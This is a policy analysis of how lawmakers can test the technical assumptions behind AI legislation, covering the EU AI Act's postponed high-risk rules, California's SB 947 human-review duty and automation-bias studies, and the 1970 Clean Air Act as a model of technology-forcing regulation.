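On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would have applied to Annex III systems six months after the Commission decided that enough of the missing support was available, and to Annex I systems 12 months after. Without such a decision, the rules would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028.

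The high-risk rules depended less on the standards than it seems. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), which prints the Commission's text beside Parliament's amendments, shows that the support could include harmonised standards, Commission guidelines or "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. The Commission might therefore have started the countdown without a finished standard on accuracy.

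The adopted law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dropped the link and made the two backstops fixed dates. The rules now start 16 months later than originally planned for Annex III systems and 12 months later than originally planned for Annex I systems. The law also created the short transition for the marking duty.

Dropping the link between the Annex III rules' start date and the standards removed only the possibility of an earlier start. Under the proposal, the rules would have started before the date now set if the Commission had made its decision before June 2027. Otherwise, they would have started on that date, whether or not the standards were ready.

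### Why the link was dropped

Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, members wanted fixed dates "to ensure predictability and legal certainty". The two members who led the work accepted that late standards made a postponement necessary, but wanted the law itself to set the dates rather than a later Commission decision.

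Businesses disagreed about whether the start of the high-risk rules should depend on the standards being ready. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by Parliament's research service, reports that the technology association CCIA Europe asked for the two fixed dates that became law. The European Outdoor Group reports that the sporting goods federation FESI also wanted the condition removed. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted to keep it because its members would depend on standards and practical guidance. Two telecoms associations asked for more time, a full year after the standards were in place.

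The recorded reasons for a fixed date concern planning, not whether anyone can write the standards. They have some merit, because under the proposal a provider of hiring software might have had only six months' notice that the rules would apply. A fixed date tells the provider when to be ready, but it may still not know by then what counts as appropriate accuracy.

The link would also have created a bad incentive, because companies supply many of the experts who write the standards, and slow work would have postponed their own duties up to the backstop date. With a fixed date, companies gain from finishing the standards early, but the Commission has less reason to hurry. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duty by itself, states that the Commission should ensure the support is ready in time. The new law has also added to the work, because the Commission must now request unified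 standards that cover both the AI Act and the existing product safety laws, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These will be simpler for companies to follow but probably harder to write.

### Who waits for protection

The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay, and campaign groups and citizens told the Commission it was unnecessary. Job seekers and loan applicants must wait 16 more months for the Act's high-risk protections, but can still rely on discrimination and data protection law.

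For some systems the effect will last much longer. Orrick notes that the rules will cover an Annex III system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Under a recital of the amending law, this exemption extends to new units of the same type and model if the design stays the same. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting Article 15. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. If rebuilding a document library does not count as a change of design, an exempt chatbot like the one in Paul and Nandy's example could become much less accurate and stay exempt.

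The Commission published no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". It estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but this figure leaves out any harm to people from faulty systems in the meantime.

Even if the high-risk rules had started on time, they might not have protected many people. According to the amending law's recitals, member states were also late to set up the authorities that enforce the Act. Providers assess their own systems for most Annex III uses, so without a standard or a working authority, hardly anyone could have told a good assessment from a bad one.

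In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the Act for demanding too much of high-risk systems, and argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels has only bought itself more time. Critics who want stricter rules could agree about the changes, since the postponement did not define "appropriate".

### Late or impossible

One explanation of the delay is that the premise was true and the work took longer than planned. Smith points out that harmonised standards have been late before. The committee was unusually large and started before the law was final. It has now produced one standard and put others out for comment. Logging and risk management do not appear to require anything beyond present knowledge.

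The order in which the drafts are arriving supports the explanation that some standards are late because there is no established technical practice to base them on. Standards about how a company organises and documents its work came first, and the one about how well its product must perform is among the last. Smith has also written that the regulator was asking for standards "in areas where there is no existing state of the art". The order is not conclusive evidence, because committees had older management standards to build on and would have finished that part first anyway.

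Paul and Nandy offer some evidence that the technical problem is manageable. They turned Articles 8 to 15 and related provisions into 43 automatic checks and tried them on two corporate AI systems. The checks found everything a manual expert audit had found, including three violations that could lead to penalties, with about 75 per cent less labour. But two systems are a small sample, and software can check a threshold only after somebody has chosen one. Here the provider declares its own robustness threshold and justifies it by its earlier results and a minimum drawn from the state of the art. This makes the choice visible, but it has the same weakness as the Illinois audits, in which auditors check a developer against its own promises.

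The premise therefore looks true for procedures and records, where only the forecast was wrong. It is also plausible for narrow systems such as credit scoring, as long as each sector gets its own thresholds. For systems built on general-purpose models, nobody has yet shown that a standard can define an appropriate level of accuracy or robustness across everything users might ask.

The finished accuracy standard should settle much of this. If it contains tests and limits that two laboratories could apply with the same result, the standards were merely late. If it instead requires each provider to choose a suitable metric and explain the choice, providers may still get their presumption of conformity, but an "appropriate" level of accuracy will mean little more than a level the provider can justify.

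## How reviewers can find and test an unstated premise

Pouget identified the doubtful premise behind the EU's high-risk rules in January 2023, 18 months before the AI Act became law and while legislators could still change the text. Most bills don't attract a specialist critic, so reviewers who work for a legislature need a method that doesn't depend on one. Intelligence analysts and military planners have developed several methods for examining the assumptions behind their own work.

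### Six steps

Adapted to a legal text, those methods give the following procedure.

1. Isolate each operative clause. Definitions, thresholds, duties, means of checking and remedies each get their own line. A sentence with two verbs often contains two duties, as Article 50(2) does when it requires output to be both marked and detectable.
2. Write down what must be true for the clause to pass each of the three tests (performance, checking and aim). Each entry should be a statement that could turn out false. "Detectors recognise nine in ten paraphrased texts" is such a statement, while "robustness" is only a topic.
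3. Ask which premises the clause would fail without. Suppose that each one is false and reread the clause. If it would still do most of its work, move on to the next.
4. Grade the evidence for the premises that remain. A measurement of the same task in real use counts most, then a controlled experiment on a similar task, then a demonstration under conditions that somebody chose, and last the word of a person with a stake in the answer.
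5. Name an observation that would show the premise false, with a number, before looking for it.
6. Choose the cheapest test that could produce that observation.

A list of suspect words can help with the second step. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) offers six questions for finding psychological assumptions in governance documents, such as whether a text treats consistent behaviour as a reason to trust an AI agent. Its scan of the AI Act flags the requirement that human overseers "properly understand" a system's capacities and limitations, which is useful because nobody fully understands a model with billions of parameters. But the scan also flags the requirement that systems "perform consistently", which a laboratory can measure regardless of what the phrase suggests about character. The paper is a conceptual analysis, so it doesn't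 show whether reviewers who use the questions find more assumptions than those who don't.

The right test depends on the premise. A pilot applies the duty on a small scale and measures whether it achieves its aim. In an adversarial trial, the reviewer pays people to try to defeat a mechanism, which suits claims about watermarks or chip tracking. An expert survey quickly shows whether a field agrees, but it collects only opinions. It is more useful if respondents give probabilities and disclose their financial interests. In trial compliance, a willing firm performs the duty before the law requires it. Success shows that the duty is possible for that firm, but is weaker evidence about other firms because volunteers tend to be better equipped.

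### Where the steps come from

The second and third steps resemble the key assumptions check, which Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, describe as a systematic effort to state and question the assumptions that guide an analyst's reasoning. Analysts write down their current conclusion, list every stated and unstated premise it needs, ask why each must be true, and keep only those the conclusion can't hold without. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* illustrates the technique with the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, in which investigators were looking for a lone white man in a white van, but the killers were a black man and a black teenager in a blue car.

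The research organisation RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army in the late 1980s. In his 2002 book on the method, James Dewar calls an assumption load-bearing if its failure would force planners to change the plan substantially, and vulnerable if plausible events could make it fail while the plan is in use. Planners concentrate on assumptions that are both. For each one, they choose a signpost, an event that would warn them that the assumption is failing. They also plan actions to keep the assumption true, and hedges in case it fails.

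The EU's compute threshold shows how this works for a law. The threshold depends on the premise that danger rises with training compute, so that premise is load-bearing. It is vulnerable because better training methods could weaken the link. A model below the threshold that performs as well as one above it is a signpost that the premise may be failing, and Llama 3.3 was such a model in December 2024. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold is a hedge against that failure.

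Reviewers can examine a bill with a pre-mortem, an exercise the psychologist Gary Klein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Before a project starts, its leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed completely, and everyone writes down possible reasons alone before anyone speaks. For a bill, reviewers might imagine that it is 2030, companies have obeyed the law for three years, and nothing has improved. This gives people who had kept quiet about their doubts a reason to mention them. The exercise is especially good at finding premises about whether compliance would achieve the bill's aim, because it assumes that companies comply.

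### Whether the techniques improve judgement

The evidence that these techniques make people more accurate is weak. American intelligence agencies adopted them widely after the failures over Iraqi weapons, but Artner and colleagues found that none of the agencies routinely measured the techniques' effectiveness. The few experiments gave mixed results. In two experiments from 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. In 2004, the Mitre Corporation tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts score each piece of evidence against every explanation. The method reduced confirmation bias only in participants without a professional intelligence background.

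In a later experiment, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) compared intelligence analysts who had just been trained in that technique with untrained colleagues from the same cohort. The untrained group was slightly more accurate. Averaging several analysts' judgements improved accuracy substantially.

Researchers also disagree about devil's advocacy, in which someone deliberately argues against the group's view. Artner and colleagues cite studies in which it sometimes made people more confident in their original view. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a doctoral dissertation that reviewed a sample of the research, found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy and two other techniques, brainstorming and the analysis of competing hypotheses, but not for the key assumptions check. The dissertation also surveyed 80 analysts at one agency, and one in three said they never used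 such techniques. Analysts with training used them more, and time pressure made no significant difference.

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people gave longer explanations for an outcome when they treated it as certain, but didn't establish that the extra reasons were right. Klein drew on this study when he wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people review a university's plan for a flu epidemic by different methods, and those who did a pre-mortem lost more confidence in the plan than the others did. The experiment didn't test whether the plan would work, so we can't tell whether their lower confidence was justified. Support for assumption-based planning comes mainly from case histories by people who used it.

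These results matter less for reviewing bills than for forecasting wars, because a reviewer needs the techniques only to produce a longer list of premises. The evidence for that use is somewhat better. RAND's own small pilot found that intelligence papers using structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes, but the writers had chosen whether to use them, so the difference may be due to more careful writers. The last three steps test whether the listed premises are true. A reviewer who skips those steps and relies on a group discussion has little reason to trust the result.

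### One clause in California

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, is a good test case for this method because its central duty seems to require no technology. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Tobey and colleagues found no such ban in any other state. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026. He had vetoed a broader version the year before.

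Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies "primarily" on such an automated decision system (ADS) must also "direct a human to corroborate the decision". The human can use personnel files, interviews, colleagues' reviews or other supporting information, or "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output". If the human can't corroborate the output or concludes that it is wrong, incomplete or misleading, the employer cannot use it.

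The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, told a hearing that such decisions should be made by people who apply "judgment, context, and compassion", according to a CalMatters transcript. The aim is therefore to stop employers from punishing people because of a machine's mistake. The second step gives at least four premises. They are about people working with software rather than software alone, but experiments can test them in the same way.

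| Test | What must be true | Would the duty fail without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The reviewer has the time and the authority to disagree with the system | Yes |
| Performance | The reviewer can get information the system didn't have | Yes, wherever the system's data is wrong |
| Checking | An investigator can tell a real review from a signature | Partly, since honest employers would still do it |
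| Aim | Reviewers reject enough wrong outputs without rejecting too many right ones | Yes |

The signed wording undermines the second premise. A staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947* (2026), describes a company whose cameras marked down delivery drivers when other cars cut in front of them. The camera system's log shows a reviewer that the driver braked hard, which supports the penalty. The reviewer has to ask the driver or watch the video to learn that another car cut in. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) describes a man who was locked out and dismissed by a company's computers because a manager had not renewed his contract in a new system. The records would have confirmed that he had no contract, and the company took three weeks to find the cause.

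Earlier versions had dealt with this by requiring the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information. The marked-up text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that the final amendments struck out those words and added the system's own data as a permitted source. LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) dates the last amendments to 21 August, eight days after the final committee vote. The full Assembly passed the bill on 30 August. In May, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office promised "human oversight and independent verification" in *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, but it dropped "independent" from that phrase in its August release, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*.

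The third premise also became weaker. The employer must tell the employee that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, but it can use the same sentence in every notice. Earlier drafts let workers ask for the corroborating evidence, while the signed law gives them only a description of their own data. In a legal dispute, the law puts the burden of proof on the employer once somebody shows that the employer used a system. A careful employer will therefore keep records, but one that sees the $500 civil penalty as a cost of business may not. Others may avoid the duty by claiming that they don't rely "primarily" on the software, just as New York employers could decide that their hiring tools didn't "substantially" assist anyone.

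### What happens when people check machines

Researchers have studied the fourth premise extensively because pilots, doctors and judges all work with automated advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow such advice without enough checking. Article 14 of the AI Act names this bias and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can interpret, override and stop them, and can stay aware of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that the article requires a human who can override the system, and that Article 26 requires the organisation using it to assign trained staff with enough authority. From December 2027, these duties will cover software that helps decide on promotions and dismissals. According to *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), the duties rest on the assumption that humans can oversee algorithms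 effectively, but studies have found that they do so poorly.

In a classic experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Half had an automated aid that usually warned them of problems. When the aid missed a problem, students with the aid responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no aid and watched the instruments themselves. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the instruments contradicted it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the participants as flight crews, which makes the result seem more worrying than it is. A reviewer who grades evidence should therefore read the original study.

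Wrong AI suggestions can also mislead professionals. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level were correct about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent.

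A study of 40 clinicians diagnosing torn knee ligaments shows why a single figure can mislead. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. In the original study, Wang and colleagues (2023) also found that the assistance raised accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. The clinicians made about 13 errors per 100 scans on their own and fewer than four with the AI, including fewer than two from automation bias. The AI prevented more errors than it caused, which supports giving it to clinicians. The result is less informative about SB 947, which relies on the human to correct the machine.

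In the experiment that most closely resembles a personnel decision (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI. When the recommendations were severely biased by race, participants followed them up to 90 per cent of the time.

Other evidence favours the premise. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screen reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score, and staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. The staff could compare the score with the caller's account and official records, whereas volunteers in many experiments have little besides the machine's advice. A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) fits this. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better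 of the two alone, but they tended to do better when the people working alone were more accurate than the AI.

Article 14's emphasis on awareness also has some support. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that training about automation bias led people to follow fewer wrong instructions, but not to miss fewer of the problems the aid didn't flag. Wrongful dismissals are errors of the first kind, so training should help. Working in pairs made no difference to either kind. That finding is relevant to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns Article 14 into questions for people assessing recruitment software. One question is whether more than one person oversees each case. Another is about "frictional" designs, which make a user stop and think before accepting an output.

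### When review adds errors

A reviewer who catches some mistakes can still increase the total number of errors. In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 decisions to discipline employees, and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 30 per cent of the wrong ones, which is 15, and leaves 35. The same reviewer wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the 950 correct ones, which is 19. The employer ends up with 54 errors, four more than without review.

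In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

where e is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of those that the reviewer catches, and w is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. With 5 per cent wrong, the reviewer's catch rate has to be more than 19 times the rate of wrongful overturning. At 2 per cent, that means catching more than 38 per cent. If the system got 20 per cent wrong, catching 8 per cent would be enough to break even. Human review therefore helps most with bad systems, and becomes harder to justify as they improve.

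How many mistakes a reviewer can catch also depends on what caused them. If 30 of the 50 wrong decisions come from wrong data, like the records of the man without a contract, a reviewer who sees only that data can't catch any of the 30. The table compares this reviewer with one who makes separate enquiries, assuming each catches half of the errors they can see.

| Reviewer (invented figures) | Wrong decisions caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors left |
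|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| The first example | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| Sees only the system's data | 10 | 19 | 59 |
| Makes separate enquiries | 25 | 19 | 44 |

On these figures, the words that legislators removed in August decide whether review does any good.

Simply counting errors also treats both kinds as equally bad, which is a value judgement. In the first example, review saves 15 employees from undeserved punishment and lets 19 others escape deserved punishment. A legislature that considers undeserved punishment twice as bad would score the errors at 100 without review (50 × 2) and 89 with it (35 × 2 + 19), so it would be right to keep the reviewer. It should still want to know the two rates, because a reviewer who catches no errors isn't worthwhile under any weighting.

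### Choosing the observation and the test

A catch rate below the break-even point, or below whatever point the legislature's weights imply, would show that SB 947's fourth premise is false. The number of overturned decisions isn't enough to show this. The reviewer in the first example overturns 34 decisions in 1,000, more than half of them wrongly. A reviewer who overturned none would be just as hard to assess without knowing how many of the decisions were wrong. An overturn rate near zero over thousands of cases is still a useful warning sign, and the state could check for it at little cost if the law required employers to report the rate, which it doesn't.

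The best test would be an adversarial trial with old disciplinary cases. Cases that had already gone to arbitration would be a natural source. A panel with access to all the evidence would first settle which decisions were wrong. Personnel managers would then review the cases under working conditions without knowing the panel's answers. Half the managers, chosen at random, would see only the data behind the output, while the other half could also interview people or read interview notes. The difference between the groups would measure how much an independent investigation helps managers identify wrong decisions.

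The trial needs many cases. With 1,000 cases, of which 50 are wrong, a measured catch rate of 30 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17 to 43 per cent, which is too wide a range to show whether review was helping. With 4,000 cases the range narrows to between 24 and 36 per cent, but at 15 minutes a case the work would take 1,000 hours for each group.

Putting in more wrong decisions would make the trial cheaper, but would probably make the reviewers look better at catching them than they are in practice. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching pictures for a target missed it 7 per cent of the time when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent of the time when only one in a hundred did. Reviewers who rarely see a wrong decision may likewise stop looking for one.

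An expert survey could come first because it would take weeks. A few employers could then try complying, which would show how long a proper review takes. Until somebody runs such a trial, the premise seems plausible where the reviewer has separate information, time and permission to disagree, and doubtful where the reviewer rereads the system's own data, though SB 947 allows both kinds of review.

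### Who could do the work

Committee staff are the obvious candidates to look for unstated premises, because they already analyse every bill and know its wording, but they work fast. The Assembly's privacy committee heard SB 947 on 23 June, a week after the author's most recent amendments. The 14-page staff analysis covers discrimination, surveillance and hiring tools that give high scores to nonsense, but not how often a human reviewer catches such mistakes. Supporters and business groups argued about safeguards and costs and didn't raise the point either. As with AB 412, important wording appeared only after the committee had voted.

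The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board does this kind of review. It examines the evidence in the Commission's draft impact assessments and can send them back. It gave the AI Act's assessment a negative opinion in December 2020 and a positive one in March 2021, after substantial revision. The Board's record shows that reviewers who can reject an assessment get better documentation. But the Board reviews only the assessments the Commission prepares, and many technical premises enter a law outside that process. Parliament and the Council added the compute threshold for general-purpose models later, during their negotiations, and the Commission prepared no impact assessment for the 2025 amendments on high-risk rules.

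From 1972 to 1995, Congress had the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study such questions. It produced about 750 reports, and a board with equal numbers from both parties and both chambers oversaw it. In 1983 OTA reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little evidence that they worked for screening employees. Five years later Congress banned most private employers from using them that way. Other things also influenced that vote, but the report had tested the key premise that lie detectors work for screening. Critics said OTA was slow and duplicated other agencies' work. A new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995, and attempts to revive it have failed.

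Part of its work has moved to the Government Accountability Office, which began technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. European parliaments kept their own offices. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology has published short, externally reviewed briefings since 1989, and Germany's Bundestag has had an assessment office run by outside researchers since 1990. Legislators rarely say what persuaded them, so it is hard to show that any of these offices changed a particular clause.

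A full assessment usually takes many months, but the Assembly voted on SB 947 nine days after its last amendment. The same premises often recur, however, including the premise that human review catches errors. In the 2026 session alone, according to Tobey and colleagues, California's legislature also passed bills that rely on licensed professionals to review AI used in psychotherapy and to exercise independent judgement over clinical software. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions provide for human intervention too. A technology office could test the premise once, keep the answer up to date, and let committee staff look it up in an afternoon.

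### When the experts work for the regulated firms

The people who know most about many premises are those the law will regulate. For example, companies that sell decision software can see how often their customers' managers reject its output, and outsiders usually can't. Legislators would have worse information if they excluded these companies, but believing them is risky. An employer that wants to avoid a duty has a reason to call it impossible, and a vendor that sells "human in the loop" features has a reason to say they work.

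A reviewer can allow for this by asking how likely a firm would be to make the same statement if it were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms call a duty infeasible in 95 per cent of cases where it is, and in 80 per cent of cases where it isn't. If a reviewer starts with even odds, hearing "infeasible" should raise the chance that the duty is infeasible only from 50 to 54 per cent. Hearing "feasible" should raise the chance that it is feasible from 50 to 80 per cent. Statements against a company's interest therefore deserve much more attention. Nvidia's private remarks to Representative Foster that it could track its chips were better evidence for legislators than its trade association's public doubts.

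Data is better evidence than either kind of testimony. A committee can ask a vendor for its customers' override rates and the cases behind them, and make the same request of a competitor with different interests. In a trial, the vendor can supply the software and explain how it works while outsiders choose the cases and decide which decisions were wrong. Otherwise the vendor may pick examples that suit it, perhaps without meaning to. Barnett and Thiergart propose a similar use of developers' knowledge, in which developers justify their assumptions to outside experts.

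Independence is a matter of degree, because academics take industry grants and many former company engineers own shares. Bill sponsors have interests too. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, gained a law it could describe to members as putting a human in charge, whether or not that human catches any errors. Reviewers should record these interests next to each piece of evidence, including evidence for the side they favour.

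## How to write a law when the technical question is still open

Testing often leaves a technical premise unproven. The best argument for legislating anyway is that some laws have worked because they required something nobody could yet do. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut exhaust pollution by 90 per cent within about five years, which it would not have done if it had waited for proof that this was possible. Cars on the road today are 99 per cent cleaner than they were then, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

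### The Clean Air Act of 1970

Earlier federal law had let officials limit emissions only as far as existing technology allowed, and the technology improved slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls. The following year Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require reductions before the technology to achieve them existed. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) quotes the chief Senate sponsor, Edmund Muskie, as saying that industries would be "asked to do what seems to be impossible at the present time". New cars had to emit 90 per cent less hydrocarbon (mostly unburnt fuel) and carbon monoxide by the 1975 model year, and 90 per cent less nitrogen oxide by 1976.

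Congress also let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the 1975 limits for one year if manufacturers had tried in good faith to meet them, effective technology was not available, and the public interest required it. The National Academy of Sciences was to study the technology independently.

Five manufacturers applied in 1972, and the EPA refused them all. The appeal ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), describes how thin the evidence was. Among some 500 test cars, only one had met both limits, and none had covered the 50,000 miles for which the limits had to hold. The EPA therefore relied on a prediction:

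emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

For Ford's cars, the EPA used an average hydrocarbon factor of 0.80, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams per mile at 50,000 miles by the EPA's factor and 0.75 by the Academy's. The limit was 0.41, so the choice of factor decided whether the technology was "available". The EPA had not explained its choice.

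The court sent the decision back. It held that the companies had to produce test data, but that the EPA had to show its method of prediction was reliable. It also compared the harm from the two possible mistakes. Suspending the limits needlessly would add little pollution, because 1974 cars already had to emit 80 per cent less hydrocarbon than uncontrolled ones. Wrongly insisting on the limits could halt production in an industry that supported about one American job in seven. An EPA official had said that the agency could relax the limits later if nobody met them. The court replied that this would hurt Ford, which seemed to be ahead, because Ford would have tooled up for equipment that made its cars perform worse than its rivals'.

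The court's comparison can be put as a formula. Insisting on a duty is the better choice if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that the premise is true, B is the loss from postponing a duty that firms could have met, and C is the loss from insisting on one that they could not. If C is four times B, the legislature should be more than 80 per cent sure before it insists. If it can cut C to the size of B by adding an escape, 50 per cent is enough. The D.C. Circuit quoted an earlier ruling to the same effect, that a "limited safety valve permits a more rigorous adherence to an effective regulation".

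In April 1973 the EPA granted the one-year suspension but still set limits for that year. Its decision, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), set weaker national limits that most models could meet through changes to the engine. For California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, it set limits strict enough to require catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases. That way, every manufacturer would learn to mass-produce converters before having to fit them nationwide.

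Most manufacturers then went further than the EPA had required. About 81 per cent of new cars in the 1975 model year had the first type of converter. According to a 1975 account in the Congressional Record, General Motors had called converters on its 1975 models out of the question, yet it fitted them to 85 per cent of its cars. The converters let engineers tune engines for fuel economy again.

Congress postponed the full limits repeatedly, as EPA's *Milestones in Auto Emissions Control* (1994) records.

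| Pollutant | Uncontrolled car (grams per mile) | Limit set under the 1970 law | Original model year | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1976 | 1.0 in 1981; 0.4 from 1994 |

The law's forecast was therefore wrong by five or six years for two pollutants and by 18 for the third, but its premise that industry could develop the technology was right. *Innovation and Technology Policy* (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007) cites an EPA estimate that the 90 per cent cut added $746 to the cost of a car. In June 1975 the White House (1975) reported an unexpected problem, that converters produced sulphuric acid in amounts that could threaten public health, and cited it in proposing a further delay.

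### What made it work

Emissions had a target, in grams per mile, that any laboratory with the right equipment could measure by a set procedure. The National Research Council explains that manufacturers must now test prototypes before they can sell a model. Manufacturers and regulators later test cars already in use, and if a model fails, the manufacturer may have to pay for a recall.

The industry also had a known route to improvement. The Council defines a technology-forcing standard as one that firms can meet with technology that has worked in experiments or pilots but is not yet widely used commercially. Muskie's "impossible" was therefore an exaggeration. *Radical Technology-Forcing*, a law review article, goes further, arguing that industry met nearly all of the first pollution standards of that era by adding existing equipment at the end of the pipe.

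The penalty was only partly credible. A manufacturer could not sell a model without a certificate, but the court thought the EPA would never shut down the industry. It mattered more who could grant a delay. In 1970 another new agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, ordered the same companies to fit automatic crash protection, which in practice meant airbags, from 1973. General Motors sold only 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, and airbags did not become standard on many models until the late 1980s. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, attribute much of the difference to how the agencies implemented the rules. The safety agency could postpone its own deadline, whereas the EPA needed an Act of Congress for any delay beyond its one-year suspension.

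Lee and colleagues think this explanation leaves out how hard the two technologies were to develop. They counted 2,108 patents on emission controls and 6,357 on car safety between 1968 and 1998. Patenting in both fields rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and rose again in the 1990s. This suggests that regulation encouraged research in both, but because the patterns were similar, patents can't explain why one mandate succeeded and the other stalled.

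The EPA also had to learn the technology for itself. The settlement of the conspiracy suit forbade carmakers to share research on emission controls, so nobody had an overview. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the agency built one from its own assessments and from hearings between 1972 and 1975.

### Which AI duties could force technology

Few of the duties in current AI laws and bills have both a measurable target and a known route.

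| Duty | Measurable target | Known route |
|---|---|---|
| Marking images and long texts | Yes: the share of marks that detectors find after set edits, at a fixed false positive rate | Yes |
| Locating chips close to a landmark server | Yes: the reply time | Yes, and Nvidia already uses it |
| Removing a person's data from a trained model | Partly: comparison with a model retrained without the data | Only expensive ones, such as training in separable parts |
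| Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability | No: testers can only count failures under stated conditions | Partly: better elicitation |
| Appropriate accuracy in a chatbot that advises on loans | Not yet | None that experts agree on |

Marking AI output is the best candidate for a deadline. The EU could set a detection rate that today's best watermarks narrowly miss and give companies three years to reach it. This would make watermarks more robust, although it would do nothing about people who use systems that add no mark. A deadline for efficient data deletion is riskier. It might push developers towards separable training, or leave them with less accurate models and no better way to delete data.

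Technology-forcing rules would be a mistake for dangerous capabilities. A carmaker normally gets a better emissions reading by making a cleaner car, but an AI developer can get a better safety result by testing less thoroughly. A strict rule that models must show no dangerous capability would therefore reward developers who do little to elicit one.

Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeated violation, which is at most 0.6 per cent of the annual revenue of any company its audit rule covers. The EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the marking duty, which is more likely to affect engineering budgets.

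### Eight ways to draft around an open question

Drafters have other devices for cases where forcing is unsuitable or the legislature wants protection in case it fails. The table applies eight of them to the invented clause "Developers shall ensure outputs are detectable". The last column shows who mainly bears the loss if it turns out developers can't make marks that survive.

| Device | Model wording | Who bears the loss |
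|---|---|---|
| Findings clause | "The Legislature finds that detectors catch 90% of marked texts after light editing." | The firm, until a court or the legislature steps in |
| Feasibility qualifier | "Marks shall survive paraphrasing as far as the agency finds technically feasible." | The public, which goes without reliable marks |
| Start date tied to a technical event | "This section applies 12 months after two laboratories reproduce the standard test." | The public, which waits |
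| Power to update numbers | "The agency may amend this figure yearly, publishing the measurements it relied on." | The regulator, which has to find the error and defend the new figure |
| Expiry date | "This section expires on 1 January 2030 unless re-enacted after independent review." | The firm before that date, the public afterwards |
| Safe harbour | "A developer that passes the published test is presumed to comply." | The public, including anyone a missed fake has harmed |
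| Pilot | "Ten developers shall comply from 2027 and report detection rates to the agency." | The ten firms |
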